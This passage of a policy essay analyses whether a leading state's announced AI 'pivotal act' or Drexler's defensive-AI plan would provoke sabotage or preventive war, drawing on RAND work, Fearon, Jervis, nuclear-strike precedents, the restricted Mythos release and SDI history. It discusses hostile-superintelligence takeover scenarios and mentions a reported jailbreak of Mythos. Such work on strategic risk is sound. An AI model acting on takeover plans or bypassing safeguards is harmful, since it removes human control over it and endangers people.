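Vagueness works there partly because everyone recognizes a blackout. Full autonomy is harder to recognize because it is a matter of degree, and Delaney calls even the recursion line fuzzy. An announced pivotal act would remove some of this difficulty because rivals would know what to fear, but they would still have to guess how close the leader was to carrying it out.

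### Would sabotage work?

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers, later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owners could rebuild data centers or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

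Both sides could be right, since sabotage might delay a project without ending it. A delay helps the rival if it can use the time to catch up or negotiate. Otherwise the rival has to attack again, and the leader will now be expecting it.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its program to avoid sabotage loses the program anyway, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still be useful because it would force the leader to spend resources on protection, and a leader that ignored early warnings would have revealed its intentions. This is a weaker claim than saying the threat would deter the leader. If threats do not stop a leader that has announced a pivotal act, the rival must either carry them out or give up.

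The risk to a rival of carrying them out depends on whether the leader can identify the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney argue that uncertain attribution weakens MAIM, because a victim that cannot identify its attacker cannot threaten it with retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja say this misunderstands the proposal, which relies on disrupting projects rather than on retaliation. Their reply is convincing on this point, but it suggests a more dangerous world, because a rival that expects to escape blame has less reason to hold back and the leader might retaliate against the wrong country.

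### The problem with protecting a data center

One response to this risk is to protect AI facilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that hardening them or putting a missile shield over them would itself provoke rivals. The RAND paper summarized in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025) recommends spreading out and strengthening data centers so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

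The worked example suggests how defenses could discourage an attack once finished but hasten one while they are being built. If protection has already cut an attack's chance of success to 40 percent, the rival waits, whatever it suspects. But if the chance is 80 percent today and the rival sees construction under way, it may decide to attack before the defenses are finished.

Drexler's plan has the same problem. Better protection against hacking helps defend against rogue AI, but it also removes a rival's mildest form of sabotage. A government that could have quietly disrupted the leader's work might have to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

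### Who is most likely to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied preventive war over AGI more systematically. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework and applied it to three scenarios. As Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the later published version, the variables are:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
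- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the other state seems, including conflict over excessive demands that it might make once it is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to the losses, chances of success and costs in the worked example. The fourth explains why a large shift in power doesn't always frighten people. Canada doesn't plan a preventive attack whenever the United States develops a better weapon, because it doesn't expect the weapon to be used against it. Every rival can tell from an announced pivotal act that a conflict is coming, at least over its AI program, but a defensive announcement leaves that uncertain.

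In the published version, attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. The case for a pivotal act rests on nearly the same beliefs, so a leading state that explained its plan honestly would also give its rivals reasons to attack it.

But the final paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly, so the leader may be the more likely attacker. A pivotal act is itself a preventive attack of this kind, since the leader would strike other projects now to avoid facing their products later. A rival that accepts the RAND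 finding should worry more about being attacked and somewhat less about its own government launching an attack.

American policy analysts are starting to consider such attacks with the United States as the attacker. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The same report says that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. The recommendation makes most sense as preparation in case this view is wrong.

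### Nuclear weapons as a reason to wait

Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that rivals have much less to fear from advanced AI than these scenarios assume. He notes that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion by the United States. If a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms does not let the United States overthrow the Kim family, a huge lead in AI may not either.

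To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. In a disarming attack, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Even if 1,000 steps each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37 percent. The rival could make the task harder by using decoys or moving missile submarines into large lakes.

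A defense would face similar problems. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small bombs into the leader's territory. Cutting military computers off from outside networks would make it harder for an AI to disable them remotely. Fearon concludes that the fear of another country reaching AGI first does not justify preemptive attacks.

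If he is right, the 0.05 in the worked example is too low. A rival whose nuclear forces survived a pivotal act could still resist an invasion or a demand that its government resign. But it would have lost its chips and would have to decide whether they were worth a nuclear war. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk and the side that cares more has an advantage. An announced pivotal act could make the bidding unusually dangerous, with the leader believing that humanity's survival was at stake and the rival believing that its independence was.

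Fearon's argument depends on limits to what superintelligence can do, and he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders. He thinks that if people may assume AI has any ability physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once. The hostile superintelligence in *AGI Ruin*, which kills everyone simultaneously with a microscopic weapon, is much closer to that unlimited AI than to the one Fearon analyzes. A rival persuaded by Yudkowsky's account would therefore have the strongest reason to attack, and "burn all GPUs" makes sense as a plan only if something like that account is true.

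A government could also be wrong about the limits. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns, as Rendall and colleagues do, that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could be enough to provoke an attack. Mazarr thinks this is not happening yet. He cites reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition with no moment of sudden defeat, in which the spread of useful AI through the economy matters as much as the best model. A declared plan to inflict such a defeat could well change their minds.

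### Strikes on nuclear programs

Governments have faced a comparable choice when an enemy was building nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear program of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it when it had fought the other country before, when the other country was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. This supports the RAND framework's emphasis on expected conflict.

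Many of the actual attacks took place during wars already under way, including the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991. In peacetime, governments often considered a strike and decided against it, as the United States did with China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Hendrycks and colleagues also recall proposals in the 1940s for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The United States did not carry them out, although it deeply distrusted the Soviets and had a nuclear monopoly to protect.

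Israel attacked in peacetime in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Using new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was nevertheless close to being able to build a bomb. The case shows that destroying the most visible facility can make a government want the weapon more, but it doesn't prove that the attack was a mistake, because nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact.

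The attacks on Iran were much larger. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a 12-day American and Israeli campaign in June 2025 that destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but still had not let inspectors in by November 2026. The agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

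Inspectors had also been unable to return to the bombed sites, and four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In *غروسي* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), an Arabic news report, IAEA head Rafael Grossi says the agency does not know where Iran's nuclear material is, and that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement. The attackers badly damaged the parts of the program they could see, but afterward they knew less about what remained. The conflict continued, and in March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

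These precedents offer only limited encouragement to a rival considering an attack on an AI leader. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither could harm its attackers nearly as much as the United States or China could. The attackers also had stronger air forces, whereas an AI rival would be attacking the state that is ahead. The precedents make open strikes on American or Chinese data centers look improbable, except perhaps in a war that has started over something else. They are a weaker guide to quiet sabotage. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, and an AI project might offer more opportunities for sabotage than a reactor does.

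The length of a useful delay also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. An attack that sets back a nuclear bomb by several years may delay it until the government that wanted it is out of power. AI developers could need only months to replace what they lost, but even that delay might save the rival if the leader was months from a pivotal act.

### Which plan crosses the threshold sooner

On almost any set of numbers, a pivotal act would give a rival reason to attack before it is complete. The rival only needs to believe that the leader can carry out the act and that an attack has a fair chance of stopping it, and it need not suspect the leader of lying. Fearon's argument and the nuclear record both suggest that the rival would still avoid open war if it could, so its first response would more likely be deniable sabotage, repeated and expanded as the leader's models improved.

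The leader's promise to act "when we are ready" makes it harder for a rival to decide when to attack. The rival would like to wait as long as possible, because the project might fail on its own. But it does not know the date, and an attack that comes a week late is useless. Each new model would force it to decide again with less time left, until it was considering a preemptive attack on an imminent threat rather than a preventive attack on a distant one.

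A rival can wait much longer before attacking if the leader's buildup is defensive, since the rival loses little at each step and may never suspect a bid for control. The greatest danger comes when the leader is about to make its own AI projects safe from sabotage, because a suspicious rival would then be close to losing its last chance to stop the leader. The leader could delay that moment by protecting hospitals, power grids and other countries' networks first and its own data centers last.

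## Whether a rival can tell defensive AI from offensive AI

How long a rival can safely wait depends on how sure it is that an announced defense is genuine. It would do better to look at what the leader is building than to take the leader's word, provided that defensive systems look different from offensive ones.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis asked whether the weapons of a given period favor attack or defense, and whether outsiders can tell a state that is arming to attack from one that is arming to protect itself. The answers give four possible worlds, which differ in how badly states suffer from the security dilemma.

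| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays | A security dilemma exists, but weapons protect their owner more than they threaten others, so peaceful states can be safe together |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and its preparation gives warning | Doubly stable |

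Jervis thought that for most of history, defense had the advantage but was hard to distinguish from offense. Europe's leaders before 1914 believed that attack had a large advantage, and they saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. They were wrong about the technology. Had they understood it, they would have been in the safest of Jervis's four worlds, where defense has the advantage and can be distinguished from offense. A rival could misjudge AI in a similar way.

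A pivotal act belongs on the left side of the table because it works only if the leader's attack can overwhelm every defense. Outsiders might not recognize the preparations, since an AI that designs microscopic machines to destroy chips could look much like one that designs medicines. But they would know from the leader's announcement what the machines were for. Jervis was mainly concerned with states that would be content to leave each other alone and arm only out of fear. A leader that has promised to shut down its rivals' projects has a real conflict with them, so seeing its weapons more clearly would not calm them.

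Drexler's plan aims for the bottom right of the table, where defense has the advantage and rivals can recognize it as defense. If defense had the advantage but rivals could not recognize it, the world would be in the top right, which would be tolerable. If an attacker needed only one route that the defenders had missed, as Yudkowsky fears, the world could end up in the top left, where offense has the advantage and rivals cannot tell it from defense. A forum post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applies the same table to AI research and places the present in the top left, the worst corner. In this version, work that makes AI more capable has the advantage over safety work, and outsiders cannot tell which an organization is doing. A leader building superintelligent defenses would be doing both kinds of work at once.

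### Drexler's argument

Drexler makes his case in section 32.3 in a few sentences, which come down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Today's defenses often rest on offensive weapons. Nuclear deterrence protects a country by threatening to destroy another, so the other country arms too.
2. Superintelligent-level AI could design and run security services that are impartial and "genuinely defensive", and that keep people physically safe whatever hostile actors want.
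3. A world with such services would be "AI-stable" and could escape the security dilemma.

The conclusion also depends on rivals being able to recognize the services as defensive. Drexler sets aside what people would perceive, but a security dilemma arises from what states perceive. Four services that his plan might include show how much this matters.

The most promising approach is proving software correct. A mathematical proof can show that a program does what its written specification requires for every possible input. Drexler's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, and he expects progress in automated theorem proving to help engineers produce more software like it. He calls such software "unhackable", which is too strong, because a proof does not protect against a faulty chip, a mistake in the specification or an employee who gives away a password. Still, proven software is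 the closest thing in computing to a fortress, which Jervis considered the clearest example of a defensive weapon because it cannot move into enemy territory.

If the leader published a program with its proof, the rival could check the proof on its own computers and then install the program. Proofs could also make the leader less reliant on offensive threats, such as American generals' hints that they might answer a crippling cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks most measures for protecting an AI industry add little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war.

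A rival has more reason to worry about the AI that writes security proofs than about the proofs. When the AI fails to prove that a program is secure, the step where it fails may expose a flaw, so the leader could use the AI to look for flaws in the rival's software. A leader with secure networks could also attack other countries' networks with less fear of being hacked in return.

Finding flaws in software is harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because the search is the same whether the searcher wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. The difference is in what the searcher does with the flaw. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and the rule fits software quite well. A *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, is useful for breaking in only while it stays secret or unrepaired, because the makers can repair it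 once it is public.

The rival could see the repairs, and would benefit from them if it used the same software, but it could not see any flaws the leader had kept for itself. A leader that repaired 5,000 flaws and hid 50 would look the same to the rival as one that repaired 5,000 and hid none. Drexler's second premise could therefore be true of an honest leader and still not help the rival identify one.

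Spy satellites can already be used to check compliance with an arms treaty or to choose targets for bombers. The rival might see the satellites and the sensors on its territory, but not how the leader's analysts used the data. Surveillance thorough enough for Drexler's plan would also help the leader find every submarine and mobile launcher, which is one of the hardest parts of the disarming attack that Fearon considers nearly impossible. A system that watched only AI chips would be less threatening, but it could miss a hidden biological laboratory.

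The first premise is strongest for missile defense, because nuclear states now protect their cities mainly by threatening their rivals' cities. Missile defense would protect the cities directly instead. A rival could count the launch sites and radars from space, but would find it harder to judge how well the software distinguished warheads from decoys. Some interceptors can also destroy satellites.

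The larger danger is that a shield would help the leader use its other weapons in a surprise attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has 600 warheads and the shield can stop 100. If the rival fires them all, 500 get through. But if the leader first destroys 500 in a surprise attack, the shield can stop the rest. Jervis noted that nuclear deterrence reverses the usual sense of which weapons are offensive and which are defensive. When neither side can protect its people, weapons aimed at cities are defensive, since their owner can credibly use them only to answer an attack. A system that protects cities is offensive, because it frees its owner to change the status quo.

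Drexler's second premise holds up well for proofs but badly for missile shields, at least if one state owns the shields. A rival would also have to judge the services together. Secure networks, a store of secret software flaws, a map of the rival's forces and a shield against any weapons that survived would give the leader most of what it needed for a disarming attack, even if its engineers had built each one for protection.

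### Further objections

Some of the preparation would produce weapons. The organizers of Drexler's design contests would end up with the best collection of attack plans in the world. They could share it with the rival to prove their good faith, but then both sides would have the plans.

The spare equipment and computing power that Drexler recommends could also alarm a rival. Jervis recalls that in January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming only for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. A rival could ask the leader in AI the same question about its spare capacity. The leader could honestly answer that nobody knows in advance how much defense a hostile superintelligence would call for, but a dishonest leader could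 give the same answer.

A country could also switch its AI services from defense to offense without any visible change. Drexler writes that high-level AI services could serve "more-or-less any range of tasks". If several powers had them, each might be afraid to use its own for conquest because the others could resist. One viewer of a video in which Drexler presented his ideas described how this deterrence could fail. In this scenario, the United States makes a breakthrough in neural network hardware, classifies it and keeps the resulting research to itself. Even if the software leaks, no other country has the machines to run it, so the United States can use its services for domination with much less risk.

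Drexler accepts that AI applied to AI research could put the first-place developer far ahead of the second, and that proprietary tools could favor the same result. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to stay ahead. A rival would therefore have to ask what the leader's services were for and who else could run services as powerful.

Even if the leader's defenses could only defend, they might harm the rival by removing its power to retaliate. Jervis cites a remark that Germany's foreign minister made in 1936 about planned fortifications on the country's western border. Once they were finished, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. The fortifications would make it easier for Germany to threaten countries that relied on France for help. A leader whose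 cities were safe from nuclear missiles could similarly put pressure on the rival or its allies.

The best reply is that nobody would need to retaliate in a world where nobody could attack. Drexler's word "impartial" suggests that he has such a world in mind, one that protects the rival as well as the leader. The transition is the difficulty, because if the leader completed its defenses a year before the rival did, the rival would depend on the leader's goodwill for that year.

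### The arms control "dead zone"

A rival that could not judge the leader's AI from outside might ask to inspect it. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states would probably refuse. They say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian versions look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine them closely to learn anything. AI is also used throughout the economy and in many kinds of weapons, so a close examination would reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

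Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is used in fewer parts of a country's military and economy. International inspectors who visit a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's conventional forces. To check an AI model, they might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the owner uses it, which could reveal military weaknesses and trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI agency like the IAEA.

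Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make weapons that are easy to recognize today harder to tell from civilian technology. Fighters in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. AI could also remove visible clues, since a warship that sails itself needs no crew quarters and could pass for a civilian cargo ship.

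One proposed remedy is for governments to create differences between defensive and offensive AI that the technology itself does not provide. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while their space programs kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. These changes made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although neither government was trying to help observers.

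Vaynman and Volpe want leading AI states and companies to do this deliberately by forming an "AI cartel". Members might put a cryptographic mark in every military AI system, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions clear enough for auditors to follow. They could refuse to supply military AI to countries that ignored the standards, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions on its members' nuclear exports. Companies might join to keep their government customers. The American chemical industry had a similar reason to support the treaty banning chemical weapons, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

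The remedy separates military AI from civilian AI, which would help a rival count the leader's military systems but not tell which were defensive. A missile shield and a program for planning a first strike would carry the same mark. Counting the marked systems also could not prove that the leader had no unmarked ones.

Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions that fit badly with either plan for stabilizing the world. Cheating must bring only small, short-lived gains, and the first state to reach AGI must not gain an advantage large enough to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the major powers to reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time. If that happens, a cartel might work, but no leader would be far enough ahead to carry out a pivotal act. If a leader did get that far ahead, its rivals could not rely on the cartel.

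### The restricted release of Mythos

The nearest real case began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public and offered it to selected defenders. The company's web page *Project Glasswing* lists 11 partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and reports that over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It wanted to give defenders a head start, as Drexler recommends, but on a far smaller scale.

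The model had already found thousands of zero-day flaws. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some were in "every major operating system and web browser" and warning that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. If the makers fixed those flaws, Chinese users of the same products would normally be safer too, even though the project excluded them.

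But Mythos is not a defensive model in any technical sense. Anthropic attributes its skill in security to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which makes it hard to see how anyone could build a version that was good only at defense. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the partners' work was to include penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and testing finished programs without looking at their internal workings. An attacker could use both skills on someone else's system. JPMorganChase was one of the project's launch partners, and its *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls Mythos an advance in cyber capability as well as in making software secure, and says that it could widen the gap between countries' abilities "overnight".

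China's first known response was to ask for access. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying a New York Times report, describes a closed-door meeting in Singapore at which a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to share the model, Mythos. Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm. Each side could reasonably distrust the other. China could have used Mythos to repair its own networks, but also to look for ways into American ones, and Anthropic could not have shared the model for defensive use alone.

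Washington soon treated the newer versions almost as weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. An official explained that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied by shutting off both models for every customer.

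American allies lost access along with everyone else. The White House had already ordered Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reported that the June order then blocked South Korean government agencies and companies that had only recently joined Project Glasswing. South Korea lost its place in this American defensive project within weeks, for reasons it did not control, and its government was assessing the situation.

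The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable became available worldwide again, but Mythos 5 initially remained limited to approved organizations (ICT Business, *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*). A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington had a say in who received this defense, even though a private company had built it.

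*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that by August, Chinese officials were privately worried that someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. In public, Beijing talked more about Anthropic and the rules for AI than about the model. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) appeared on August 31, shortly before planned US-China talks. Two weeks later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". He was answering an essay in which Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*), so his words are weak evidence of how Beijing saw Mythos.

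The reported private fears are better evidence, although they reached the public through journalists. They suggest that a defensive label, respectable partners and a stream of repairs did not convince a government without access that the AI was defensive. They do not suggest that China panicked. It asked to join, complained and prepared for talks. Anthropic had promised only a head start for defenders and had no plan to keep expanding until nobody could threaten them. JPMorganChase expects China to develop comparable technology. If it does, American officials would have to judge from outside whether a restricted Chinese model was protecting Chinese banks or searching for flaws in American banks.

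## Arms buildups in answer to an announced defense

A rival that cannot tell whether the leader's defenses are genuine may build enough weapons, or weapons of the right kind, to get through them whatever their purpose. Such an arms buildup differs from copying the defense, which would protect the rival's own people but bring it no closer to penetrating the leader's shield. If both sides had shields, the result would be fairly close to what Drexler hopes for, whereas a rival that kept adding missiles to overcome the leader's shield would create an arms race.

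The closest historical test is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defense program nicknamed Star Wars. The United States announced it long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Soviet archives now show how Moscow responded.

### Why Soviet leaders feared a shield

In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He wanted to stop Soviet missiles before they reached American or allied soil. In the speech, given on March 23, he ordered only a research program, and he warned that the scientists might not finish before the end of the century. He said the United States wanted neither military superiority nor political advantage.

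But Reagan also promised to keep modernizing America's nuclear forces, and he conceded that defenses paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, took that view within three days. Hartman (1983), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, reported Andropov's charge that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back. Andropov argued that both countries had agreed that offensive and defensive weapons were inseparably linked when they negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited missile defenses since 1972.

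This argument was more than propaganda, since American intelligence analysts reasoned about Soviet defenses in the same way. According to a US estimate from the time, quoted in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet commanders would have little confidence in their defenses against a full American attack, but would value them against retaliation by forces that a Soviet strike had already weakened. Soviet leaders judged the American shield in combination with the missiles the United States was building that could destroy hardened targets, and others it was preparing to station in Europe, only minutes from Soviet territory.

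The Soviet Union at first did very little in response to Reagan's missile defense initiative. In August 1983 it proposed a treaty banning space weapons and suspended its own anti-satellite tests, but Podvig finds that both steps mainly continued earlier policy. The commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry scheduled about 20 meetings for that summer quarter, and none dealt with the initiative.

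### The offer to share the shield

Reagan answered the fear of a first strike by offering to share missile defenses with the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for October 11, 1986, he told Mikhail Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik that the United States would sign a treaty promising to share the benefits of strategic defense once both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He argued that without those missiles, nobody could combine defenses with a disarming strike.

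Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. He said the Americans would not let the Soviet Union have oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, so sharing their most advanced technology would amount to "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he didn't think Reagan knew what the project contained.

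The next day they nearly agreed to eliminate all their strategic nuclear weapons within ten years. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the last session shows the talks breaking down over the word "laboratory". Gorbachev wanted both sides to confine testing of space defenses to laboratories for those ten years. Reagan refused, having promised Americans he would not give up SDI. He asked why anyone would object to a defense against missiles that no longer existed. Gorbachev objected to the years in between, when the Soviet Union would be dismantling its missiles while the United States developed a system that could neutralize the rest.

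A rival could raise the same objection to the transition period in Drexler's plan.

Gorbachev's position is still puzzling, because he had told Reagan the day before that SDI did not worry the Soviet Union militarily and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". He may have been bluffing. Podvig suggests that Soviet political leaders were also trying to restrain their own defense industry, which wanted a Soviet version of SDI and which they were not confident they could control.

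### How the Soviet Union came to prefer cheap countermeasures

The first large Soviet program copied the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. The Soviet defense industry went ahead anyway and used SDI to win support for projects it already wanted.

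On July 15, 1985, the Soviet government approved two packages of research and development. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons, along with nearly every Soviet space rocket and satellite then under development. The government aimed to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defense, but did not commit to deploying anything.

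Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The government approved two programs in 1987. *Protivodeystviye*, or "counteraction", would help missiles get through. Its engineers studied faster-burning engines, which would give the defense less time to hit a missile during launch, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also worked on decoys and on warheads that could maneuver or glide. In one design, a heavy missile carried eight separate second stages, which would give the defense eight targets early in the flight. The other program, *Kontseptsiya-R*, brought together weapons for destroying the satellites the shield would depend on.

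Podvig's archival record makes it possible to follow individual projects from proposal to outcome:

| Project | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Skif | Laser station to attack satellites, begun in 1976 | A mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work stopped by September |
| A-135 | Missile defense of Moscow, begun before SDI | Entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| Protivodeystviye measures | Getting missiles through a shield | Remained contingency plans; the military deployed none of them |
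| Albatros | Missile with a gliding warhead | The government canceled the missile in 1989, but the glider flew twice in 1990 |
| Naryad-V | Anti-satellite interceptors on silo-based missiles | One suborbital test in November 1990 |
| IS-MU | Improved ground-launched anti-satellite weapon | In service from April 1991 to August 1993 |

The countermeasures were chosen partly because they were cheaper. Soviet planners put the cost of Kontseptsiya-R at about 5 percent of D-20 and less than 1 percent of SK-1000. The second figure exaggerates the savings, because SK-1000 included a space station and the Soviet space shuttle, and Podvig warns that all Soviet military cost estimates are very unreliable. Neither figure compares the countermeasures with SDI, but a Soviet source claimed in 1985 that an efficient set would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system. The Heritage Foundation's *In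 the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner*, written in support of SDI, called this perhaps the most extreme claim on the subject and argued that countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics thought.

Besides price, there were technical and political reasons. By 1987, Soviet studies rated the prospects for missile defense much lower than they had two years earlier. Engineers had also learned enough about SDI to design against it, mostly with technology they already had. They could build the countermeasures into the next generation of missiles, due in the mid-1990s, so they did not need a crash program. Once arms talks were making progress, Gorbachev had a political reason to hold back the more provocative projects. Officials removed the weapons-related experiments from the Skif mock-up three months before its launch, probably because tests in orbit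 would have undercut his demand to keep such work in laboratories.

Soviet leaders had less reason to fear the SDI shield once they were confident that they could defeat it. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. In 1985 they had been arguing that SDI would force them to build more long-range missiles instead of cutting them, according to a private note by Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam that the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. They didn't carry out that threat, but they did invest in making their missiles better at penetrating defenses.

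The United States had spent over $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media. The Soviet glider outlasted both SDI and the Soviet Union. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and put a descendant, Avangard, into service in 2019.

This history suggests that an affordable countermeasure can make a preventive attack less likely, because a rival that expects to get through the finished defense has less to lose by waiting.

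### Nitze's cost test

Some American officials worried from the start about provoking a buildup. In February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, proposed that the United States deploy a defense only if it was effective, could survive an attack and was "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that each addition to the defense had to cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it.

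In *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a secret White House directive on how officials should describe the program, Reagan explained that a fragile defense would tempt an enemy to strike it first in a crisis, and that a defense that cost more to extend than to overcome would encourage the enemy to add missiles.

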